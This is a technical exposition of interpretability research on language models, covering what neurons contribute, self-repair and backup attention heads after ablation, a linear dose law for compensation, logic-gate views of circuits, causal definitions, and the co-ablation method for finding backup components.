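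*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron's inputs seem to mix religion with computer security, but its output has the same function in both cases.

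The same neuron has a clear meaning but isn't specific to one task. It contributes "John" to two unrelated facts and could do so in any other task that calls for the name, so removing it might damage all of them. If Cammarata and the others are right, researchers can more easily work out what a shared neuron does, but they still have to test which tasks depend on it.

A single fact can also depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used selected neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron can thus be a meaningful unit without detecting everything in a broad category.

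### What localizers leave out and patching includes

Contrast localizers and patching treat shared components in opposite ways. Suppose a unit's activation represents the first number in a prompt, divided by ten. The model uses this unit to add, compare and repeat numbers.

A localizer for addition might compare prompts that ask for a sum with prompts that ask the model to repeat the numbers. If both sets contain the same numbers, a unit that represents those numbers will have the same average activation in each set. The localizer will therefore miss the unit, although the model cannot add without it.

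With patching, the researcher might compare "47 + 36" with "21 + 36". The unit's activation is 4.7 on the first prompt and 2.1 on the second, and copying the second value into the first run changes the sum from 83 to 57. The unit therefore gets a high score, and the researcher includes it in the addition circuit. But the same kind of test would also place it in the circuits for comparing and repeating numbers. The corrupted prompt changes the content the model operates on, so patching finds any component that carries that content, including components that many tasks use.

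Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even recording their values imprecisely can ruin the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues suspect that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected such units when they looked for a language network, which would explain why removing the selected units did so much damage. Size alone would not raise a unit's t-value, because multiplying all its activations by 20 multiplies the statistic's numerator and denominator equally. The concern still applies if the large units also respond consistently to the contrast.

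A better control prompt can reduce these errors but not eliminate them. If the control contained no numbers, a localizer would find the number unit, but it would also select units that respond to every other difference between arithmetic and ordinary text. To learn whether the number unit is used only for addition, a researcher would have to disable it and test the model on comparing and repeating numbers as well as adding them.

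## Why can removing an important component change so little?

Disabling a component measures the model's reliance on it only if the other components' contributions stay the same, which they don't in the Mary and John task.

### Backup heads in the Mary and John task

Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's three primary Name Movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. The margin of the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight other heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Wang and colleagues had already identified these eight and named them Backup Name Movers. Removing the primaries and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The ratio would be 1 if neither group's effect depended on the other.

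Gong and colleagues then tested whether the backups' increased contribution had limited the fall in the margin. They removed the primaries again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had risen, perhaps because other components offset part of the new loss.

Ablating one group at a time therefore underestimates both groups, as with any redundant pair.

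### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball), and proceeded as follows:

1. They measured the direct effect of every attention and MLP block on the logit of the model's top answer.
2. They ablated one block by overwriting its output with values from 15 other prompts in turn.
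3. They measured the direct effect of every later block again and added up the changes.

The sum in the last step is the compensation for ablating block $k$:

$$C_k = \sum_{l > k} \left( DE_l^{\,\text{ablated}} - DE_l^{\,\text{intact}} \right)$$

If a block contributes 1.0 and the later blocks together contribute 0.7 more once it is gone, the logit falls by only 0.3.

In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention blocks barely changed. Several late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the logit of the top answer, now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

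The study's other well-known figure, 92%, measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating a layer's direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP blocks that lowered the logit less. The name "Hydra effect" properly refers only to later attention blocks that contribute more, so neither figure measures the Hydra effect alone.

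Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused backup heads. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it favors networks that can work without any one part. But Chinchilla's developers trained it without any form of dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may still encourage it in other models.

### Taking over and ceasing to erase

McGrath and colleagues use two small formulas to show how different kinds of network can give the same ablation result. Suppose an early component's output $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the final output is $y = x + f(x, u)$.

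- If $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ and switches to $u$ otherwise, the output is always $u$. A later component replaces whatever the early one loses.
- If $f = -x$, the output is always 0. A later component erases whatever the early one adds.

In both networks, changing $x$ has no total effect. The early component supplies the entire output in one network, while in the other none of its contribution remains in the output. The ablation alone cannot distinguish the two networks.

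Real compensation is usually partial. In the table, an early head contributes 1.0 to the margin until a researcher removes it.

| | Later component before | Later component after | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The later component takes over | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| The later component stops erasing | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The margin falls by 0.3 in each row, but the later component performs the early head's function only in the upper row. The lower row follows an example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, where Rushing and Nanda (2024) call the mechanism anti-erasure.

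Copy suppression, which Callum McDougall and colleagues described in 2023, is a known case of erasure. They studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name in the Mary and John task. The head suppresses whatever word the model is currently predicting. When researchers remove the Name Movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress. Rushing and Nanda recount that this explains part of the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues saw.

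MLP neurons can also erase an attention head's output. Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in Llama 7B and examined the tokens where that head normally contributes most. On over 40% of these tokens, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP block made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Which neurons respond depends on the prompt. In a similar test on the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that responded most strongly on more than 16% of tokens. A search for neurons that always compensate for a given head would therefore miss most of the neurons involved.

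### Rescaling what remains

Some compensation requires no change in any attention head or neuron. The rescaling step before the unembedding, called LayerNorm, divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and so enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect on the right word's logit when nothing else responds:

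$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, "logit" is the original logit, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Rescaling has restored 0.19 of the lost 0.5. A 2% change matters this much because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's share.

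Ablating a head that strongly supports the next word tends to shorten the residual stream, because the head's output usually points in a similar direction to the outputs of other components that support that word. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, resample ablation shortened the stream 91% of the time, mean ablation 99% of the time and zero ablation every time. Zero ablation of a last-layer head sometimes raised the right word's logit even though the head had been supporting that word.

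Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat the figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme percentages for individual tokens at 0 and 100. Rescaling explains less of the backup behaviour in the Mary and John task. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

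### How complete is the repair?

The Mary and John sentences and the factual prompts are narrow tests, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers at once. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated one head at a time on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B. They repeated the experiment in several model families and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

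If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. After the same head was ablated, the model could compensate for almost none of the head's direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case it predicted the right word better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

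They also point out that partial repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because components vary widely in importance. If compensation reduces a measured effect from 3.0 to 0.9, the component still stands out among others with effects near 0.1. The risk of missing a component is greater when its importance is borderline, or when the task is narrow and the repair happens to be complete.

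### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their view, later components already respond to a given component in the intact model, and ablating it only changes how much there is to respond to.

An ordinary ablation cannot test this idea, because it compares only two states. The table shows three made-up components that an early component influences.

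| Early component's signal | Suppressor | Graded backup | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The suppressor, the graded backup and the switch each contribute 0.7 more when the signal is gone. At half the signal, the suppressor and the graded backup have made half of that change, while the switch's contribution has not changed. Researchers therefore have to weaken the signal gradually to distinguish a switch from the other two.

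Ahmad and colleagues do this with pairs of prompts that have opposite answers. Let $a$ be a component's activation on a prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt. They define

$$m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a, \qquad a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

and call $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the component has its natural value. At $\lambda = 0$ it has the midpoint, which carries no information about which prompt of the pair the model is reading. At $\lambda = -1$ it has the partner's value, as in activation patching.

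Every ablation that replaces the activation with some value $v$ also has a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a component's activations are 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and 5 and 4 for another pair. The average of the four is 4.25. These are the doses when a researcher ablates the component on the true statements:

| Replacement value | Dose for the pair 6 and 2 | Dose for the pair 5 and 4 |
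|---|---|---|
| Average (4.25) | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Zero | −2 | −9 |
| 6, taken from another true statement | 1 | 3 |

Here, zero ablation pushes the component far beyond its value on the false statement instead of removing the signal. Mean ablation roughly neutralizes the signal for one pair and half reverses it for the other, and resampling can strengthen it.

This also happens in real models. Mean ablation of head 9.6, one of the Name Movers, gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. A researcher who thinks they are ablating every prompt equally is therefore giving each a different dose. This may explain some of the variation Rushing and Nanda observed between tokens.

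### A straight-line law

Ahmad and colleagues had four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) judge whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the detail it asserted. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

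In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Swapping these core neurons' activations for the partner's values removed 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. To find other components that might respond to the core, the researchers used the weights alone to select neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". The core could influence 81 of them.

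They measured each direction's contribution $E$ as the margin lost when its activation took the value it has on the partner prompt, with the core at the mirror-image dose there. A negative value means that the direction was working against the right verdict. Their law is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes without the core's signal, and it may differ between true and false statements. The slope $\gamma$ is how strongly the core's signal changes that contribution. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

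In the last layer of the Qwen model, one neuron's own contribution is −1.79 and its slope is −1.16. The table compares the law with measurements on true and false statements.

| Dose | Law | Measured, true | Measured, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact model) | −2.95 | −2.86 | −2.88 |
| −1 (core fully swapped) | −0.63 | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| −3 | 1.70 | 2.93 | 3.22 |
| −7 | 6.34 | 4.08 | 4.65 |

The neuron pushes strongly against the right verdict in the intact model and much less after the swap. At larger negative doses it pushes toward the right verdict, but the line is inaccurate there, too low at −3 and too high at −7. Ahmad and colleagues limit their claim about the law to doses between −1 and 1, the range between the activations that the two prompts naturally produce.

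Of the 81 directions, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. A component that switched on abruptly would also have a slope, so the researchers tested the shape of the response at doses they had left out of the fit. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained from 65% of the variance (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama). Sharp switches would have produced much larger errors. But slightly curved lines predicted the new points better than straight ones, so the evidence is stronger for a smooth response than for an exactly linear one.

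### The law in the Mary and John circuit

Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the task and the directions themselves, so they repeated the test on heads that earlier researchers had identified in GPT-2 small. They varied the dose of heads 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The seven were head 10.0, which is the remaining primary Name Mover, head 10.7 and five backups.

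Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The slopes of the five backups add up to only about −0.31. By this measure, reduced suppression offsets more of the loss than the backups do. The backups play a larger role in the figures from Gong and colleagues, but those figures measure direct contributions under a different intervention, which removed all three primaries.

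Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response that at first did not seem to fit the law. It receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7. When the researchers controlled both head 10.7 and the core, head 11.10's response became nearly straight, and a line explained 97% of its variance, up from 41%. A component's response can therefore appear complicated because the signal from the component under study passes through another one first.

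### Why no reaction to damage is needed

Moving from the intact model to a dose of 0 changes a direction's contribution by

$$E(0) - E(1) = -\gamma$$

For the Qwen neuron this is a rise of 1.16. The neuron performs the same calculation as before on an input with less of the core's signal, so nothing in the network has to detect that a component is missing. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would record 1.16 of compensation and might wrongly conclude that the neuron had responded to the damage.

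The weights support this account. The core affects a neuron on every run if the neuron's input weights point in nearly the same direction as the vector that the core adds to the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues measured this alignment without running the models on any prompts and found that it predicted which directions would have the steepest slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. For the ten later heads in GPT-2 small, only the weights that help determine where a head attends showed such a relation, with a correlation of 0.82, so the Name Movers seem to influence the later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend.

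Fixed slopes would also explain why compensation was so predictable in the Chinchilla model. If later MLP blocks always subtract 70% of what an attention block adds, ablating that block will produce compensation equal to 70% of its direct effect on every prompt.

Whether a small ablation effect is misleading depends on what later components do in the intact model. For example, a head may have a direct effect of 1.0 even though ablating it changes the output by only 0.3. If a later component suppresses 0.7 of the head's effect in the intact model, the head's net contribution is 0.3, so the ablation measures it correctly and the direct effect overstates it. If a backup component supplies the missing 0.7 only when the head is removed, the head contributes 1.0 in the intact model, and the ablation understates it.

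To tell which case applies, a researcher needs a component's contribution at a dose of 1 as well as its slope. A negative slope shows only that the core's signal lowers the component's contribution, and the component may still support the answer. The suppressor and the graded backup in the earlier table both have a slope of −0.7, so Ahmad and colleagues would count both as counterweights. One of their Mistral directions has an own contribution of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it supports the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model. The eight backup heads also favoured the right name before anyone removed the primaries.

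### Limits of the law

The main experiments cover a single task with a one-word answer. The researchers selected directions by the words they promote or suppress, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. They did not show that counterweights account for all of the compensation in these models. The importance of individual counterweights also varies widely. After a full swap of the core in Gemma, one counterweight supplied 31% of the remaining margin on true statements, while the featured counterweight in Llama supplied 1.7%.

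A more serious difficulty is that standard ablations often give doses outside the range where the law holds. To explain compensation in those cases, we have to assume that a counterweight's contribution keeps rising as the dose falls, even if it does not follow the line. This assumption is plausible, since most of the responses flattened out at extreme doses instead of reversing, but it is weaker than the law.

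Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that true switches may exist. A switch would be a component that the core does not influence in the intact model but that becomes active once the core is removed, and it would not fit their account. They found no clear case among the components they tested. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, the backups also responded gradually, and their response grew as the researchers removed more of the primaries. But neither result rules out switches elsewhere.

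The prediction from weights ranks the slopes by size but gives neither their exact values nor their signs, so it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay. Alignment also correlates about as well with a direction's contribution in the intact model. Since that contribution equals own + $\gamma$, the two correlations are hard to separate.

LayerNorm, a separate mechanism, explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked for it. However, they replaced the core's activation with another natural value, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, while deleting a component usually does. Their result therefore does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%.

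### Why training produces self-repair

Nobody deletes a model's attention heads in normal use, so protection against deletion seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that it might help during training. If weight updates occasionally break a component, a process they call natural dropout, a network that can work without that component will lose less performance. They present this as a conjecture and do not test it.

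Rushing and Nanda consider the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. Several heads can then perform the same task, and a later one does so only if an earlier one has not. This would produce self-repair without training for robustness. It would also fit the dose law, since a component that corrects the remaining error contributes less when the core has already contributed more.

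Some of their experiments support the hypothesis. When they gave the Backup Name Movers the residual stream that the primary Name Movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. The backups can therefore do the task but usually lack the right input. They also found heads that contribute less when their own output is already in the stream they read, as if that output marked the task as done. But heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, do not seem to benefit from self-repair. The Mary and John circuit also depends on a chain of different steps, which is hard to describe as a series of improvements to one draft.

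The dose law explains what happens during an ablation but not why training creates so many negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in the four models before instruction tuning, so the cause must be the original training on text. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the erasing components adjust the model's confidence in its predictions. If they do, training could favour them for that reason alone, and self-repair would be a side effect.

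## How can backup components be found?

A backup component matters little in the intact model, so researchers have to test it while the component it backs up isn't working. They can run the model on a corrupted prompt, where no component carries the right information, or ablate the primary components first.

### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to explain the problem. Components A and B both feed a component C, and only C affects the output. In an OR gate, either A or B is enough to activate C, while in an AND gate C needs both.

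Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built both gates in a one-layer transformer, along with a third that they call an ADDER. If $x$ is the sum of the outputs of A and B, then C computes:

- AND: $\max(0,\ x - 1)$
- OR: $1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$
- ADDER: $\max(0,\ x)$

A and B each output 1 when they work, except that B outputs 1.5 in the ADDER.

| Working components | AND | OR | ADDER |
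|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising begins in the top row, with everything working, and corrupts one component. Denoising begins in the bottom row and restores one. For component A, the output changes as follows:

| Test | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the clean run | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 2.5 → 1.5 |
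| Restore A in the corrupted run | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Corrupting A reveals its role in the AND gate but not in the OR gate, and restoring A does the reverse. Ablation, like corruption, starts from a working model, so it also misses OR gates. Attribution patching misses them too, because the gradient of the OR formula is zero around $x = 2$.

Chen and colleagues therefore run both tests and compare the connections each test finds. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. For example, several S-Inhibition Heads fed one Backup Name Mover. The AND gates joined heads with different functions, as when an induction head needed both a Duplicate Token Head and a head that attends to the previous token.

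Using both tests also made the search more repeatable. For circuits of 1,000 connections found with EdgePruning, an algorithm that learns which connections to keep, repeated searches using both tests differed by about 90 fewer connections on average than repeated searches using noising alone. But the labels depend on how the search is run. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections appear only in the larger one and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits equal in size to limit this mislabeling. Even so, ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while EdgePruning found many more ADDER connections than AND or OR connections.

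Denoising can also miss a backup that contributes little in the clean run, because it copies the backup's clean output. According to Gong and colleagues, head 10.6 in GPT-2 small, a documented Backup Name Mover, directly contributes 0.07 to the right name's margin in the intact model and 0.21 once the primary Name Movers are removed. Copying its clean output into a corrupted run would add only roughly 0.07, so the head would again look unimportant.

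### Overdetermination

An outcome is overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough on its own to produce it. Suppose two people each drop a lit match in dry grass, and either match alone would have started a fire. Taking away just one match would not have prevented the fire, so if a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, neither match caused it.

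Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers inherit this problem from the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalized in 1973. Ablation and noising test whether the output changes when a component is removed or corrupted, so they systematically miss components that are each sufficient to produce the output. Testing more prompts doesn't help.

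Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causality that handles such cases by letting the test hold other variables fixed. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives the third version of their definition. Let $X = x$ and the outcome $\varphi$ both have occurred in a model $M$ under circumstances $u$. Then $X = x$ is a cause of $\varphi$ if there are a different value $x'$ and a set of other variables $W$, with actual values $w^*$, such that

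$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w^*]\ \neg\varphi$$

The outcome does not occur when we change $X$ and hold $W$ at its actual values. $X$ can include several variables, as long as no smaller subset of them passes the same test.

In an OR gate with both components active, changing A while holding B at its actual value leaves the output unchanged. The output changes only if we change both, so under this definition the pair is the cause and A is part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one in this sense. The two earlier versions of the definition count A as a cause by itself.

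The result is different when the backup is idle, meaning that the primary component produces the output and the backup would act only if the primary failed. If we hold the backup at its actual value of zero and remove the primary, the output disappears, so only the primary is a cause of the output. Gong and colleagues did the same when they froze the backup heads at their outputs in the intact model. This is the right way to test what produced an output, but a researcher who plans to disable the primary also needs to know what would produce the output afterwards.

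Another approach, Wright's NESS test, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some sufficient set. In the OR gate, A and B both pass because each is sufficient by itself. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition. Denoising is similar in that it tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour.

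### Removing a known set first

These definitions all involve sets of variables, but there are too many sets of components to search them all. The 141 attention heads of GPT-2 small other than the primary Name Movers form about 3.2 trillion sets of eight.

Gong and colleagues avoid the search by asking a narrower question: given a primary set $S$ that the researcher already knows, which components become more important when $S$ is removed? Their method, conditional co-ablation, tests each candidate $u$ twice. Let $z_M$ be the model's logits after the components in $M$ are ablated, and $z_0$ the logits of the intact model. The candidate's effects with and without the primaries are

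$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

and its score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

A component that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is. The size of a change $v$ in the logits is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2$$

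where $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to word $i$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Raising every logit equally counts as no change, because it doesn't affect the output probabilities, and changes to very unlikely words count for little. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer to compute the score.

For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, the method needs 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact run. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

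### Why measurements of the intact model can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements of the intact model cannot distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their example is an OR gate. Let $q$ be 1 if the primary is present and 0 if it is not, and let $b$ be the activation of the backup. The output is

$$y = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

A third component, $n$, is active but has no influence on the output.

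| Measurement | Backup $b$ | Irrelevant $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the output in the intact model | $1 - q = 0$ | 0 |
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablation without the primary | 1 | 0 |

The components match in the first three rows and differ only in the last, so any score calculated from only the first three rows must rank them equally.

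The proof covers scores that use these three properties of one component at a time. It doesn't cover scores based on weights, attention patterns or correlations between components, and some of those identify the backups well.

### What the score adds up

The change in a candidate's effect has an exact interpretation in terms of interactions. Write $\delta_M$ for the loss from ablating the set $M$. The interaction between two components is what their joint removal costs beyond their separate costs:

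$$I_{u,s} = \delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_u - \delta_s$$

Interactions among three or more components are defined similarly, as what remains after subtracting all the smaller terms. Gong and colleagues show that

$$\delta_{u|S} = \delta_u + \sum_{s} I_{u,s} + \sum_{s,\,s'} I_{u,s,s'} + \dots$$

where the sums run over all pairs, triples and larger groups that join $u$ to members of $S$.

In the OR gate, the interaction between the primary and the backup is 1, so the backup's effect without the primary is 0 + 1 = 1, as in the last row of the table.

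Suppose there are two primaries and a backup, any one of which is enough. Ablating any one or two of the three does not reduce performance, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Ablating all three reduces performance by 1, which is entirely a three-way interaction. Testing every pair would therefore show no effect, but removing both primaries and then ablating the backup would show the whole effect. Because the formula is a sum, positive and negative interactions can also cancel, so a component with strong interactions could receive a low score.

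The interactions in the Mary and John circuit are large. Removing the primaries and the backups together lowers the margin of the right name by 1.30, and the interaction between the two groups accounts for 0.72 of that. A version of the score that included only pairwise interactions found the backups almost as well, though it needed twice as many runs, so most of what the score detects seems to come from pairs of heads.

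### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the score on the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small. They measured its success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing gives 0.5. AtP* GradDrop, in the second row below, refines attribution patching.

| Score for each head | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
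| Effect of ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP* GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation | Primaries removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in AtP* GradDrop | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in effect of ablation (co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the primaries' activity | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

Comparing two states matters much more than the choice of importance measure, since the gradient score improves from 0.665 to 0.938 when it too measures growth. But 0.665 is the best result only among scores that rate each head's importance in the intact model. The last two rows show that the intact model contains enough information to find these backups. The attention score requires knowing what the heads do and which word is the right answer, but the correlation score, like co-ablation, requires only the primary set.

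A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can also have many errors at the top when few candidates are correct. The eight heads with the highest co-ablation scores include only four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 include about six. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the ROC-AUC to 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction because the interaction formula applies to it directly and division is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

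The labels might favour co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by disabling the Name Movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five dormant heads from attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. Co-ablation reached 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for ordinary ablation and 0.955 for correlation with the primaries.

### The researcher must supply the primary set

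Co-ablation finds backups for a given set of components, but the researcher has to choose that set by other means. To test how much the choice matters, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the true primaries in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. When they removed these sets instead of the primaries, the ROC-AUC for the documented backups fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage this does.

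An incomplete primary set did little harm, since one Name Mover was enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Unrelated heads did more harm. Adding one to the three true primaries lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

The primary set becomes harder to choose as redundancy increases, because ablating components one at a time may not identify any primary components. Denoising or measuring direct effects could identify the first ones, as measuring direct effects did for the Name Movers. Once co-ablation has found some backups, the researcher can add them to the primary set and search again for their own backups.

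### Completing the circuit

Adding the listed backups to a circuit should also make it respond to damage as the full model does. Gong and colleagues removed the primaries from the full model and from the circuit running alone, then compared how much the margin fell in each. The difference between the two drops is the circuit's incompleteness. It was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight heads ranked highest by co-ablation lowered it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

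Lower incompleteness doesn't show that the added heads are the right ones. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the primaries were removed lowered it further, to 0.18, but only one of those heads was a documented backup. In another test, the researchers removed the primaries together with each method's top eight heads, and compared the resulting margins with those after removing the documented backups. Co-ablation came closest, with an average difference of 0.99, versus 1.24 for random heads and 1.79 for heads correlated with the primaries. But 0.99 is large in a model whose intact margin is 2.57.

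### Other mechanisms and models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so further tests need a different standard. To measure how much repair each head in GPT-2 small performs, Gong and colleagues removed a primary set, froze the head at its intact output, and recorded any further loss. Across four primary sets with three kinds of prompt each, the score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Outside the documented example, the score is a weak guide to which heads perform repair.

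Another test used eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on repeating a random sequence. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads. In all eight models, removing these heads along with ten others chosen by co-ablation did more damage than removing them along with ten random heads. The difference ranged from 1.9 times as much damage in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5 7B.

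These results are weaker evidence for backups than they appear. Any head that matters for the task can do well on the test, including heads that already matter in the intact model. AtP* GradDrop, which never removes the primaries, did about as well as co-ablation, with average ratios of 6.9 and 6.7 respectively. In three of the eight models, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the heads found by co-ablation.

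### Dormant backups or standing counterweights?

Gong and colleagues describe backup components as dormant until the primary components fail, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components already respond to the primary ones in the intact model.

These descriptions conflict only if a backup stays inactive until the damage passes some threshold. In the formula $y = q + (1-q)b$, the backup contributes $1 - q$ when $b = 1$. This is zero in the intact model, where $q = 1$, and 0.5 when the primary is half removed. The backup in the proof is therefore dormant in the intact model, and its contribution falls linearly as $q$ rises, which also makes it a counterweight by the definition of Ahmad and colleagues.

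Gong and colleagues have data on this question, because they also removed the primaries gradually:

| Share of primaries' output removed | Size of backups' output (intact = 1) | Margin lost by also ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise in almost equal steps from the start, as expected from a standing response. The backups also have some effect before any primaries are removed, so they are not fully dormant. But these are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and a collection of switches with different thresholds could produce the same straight lines.

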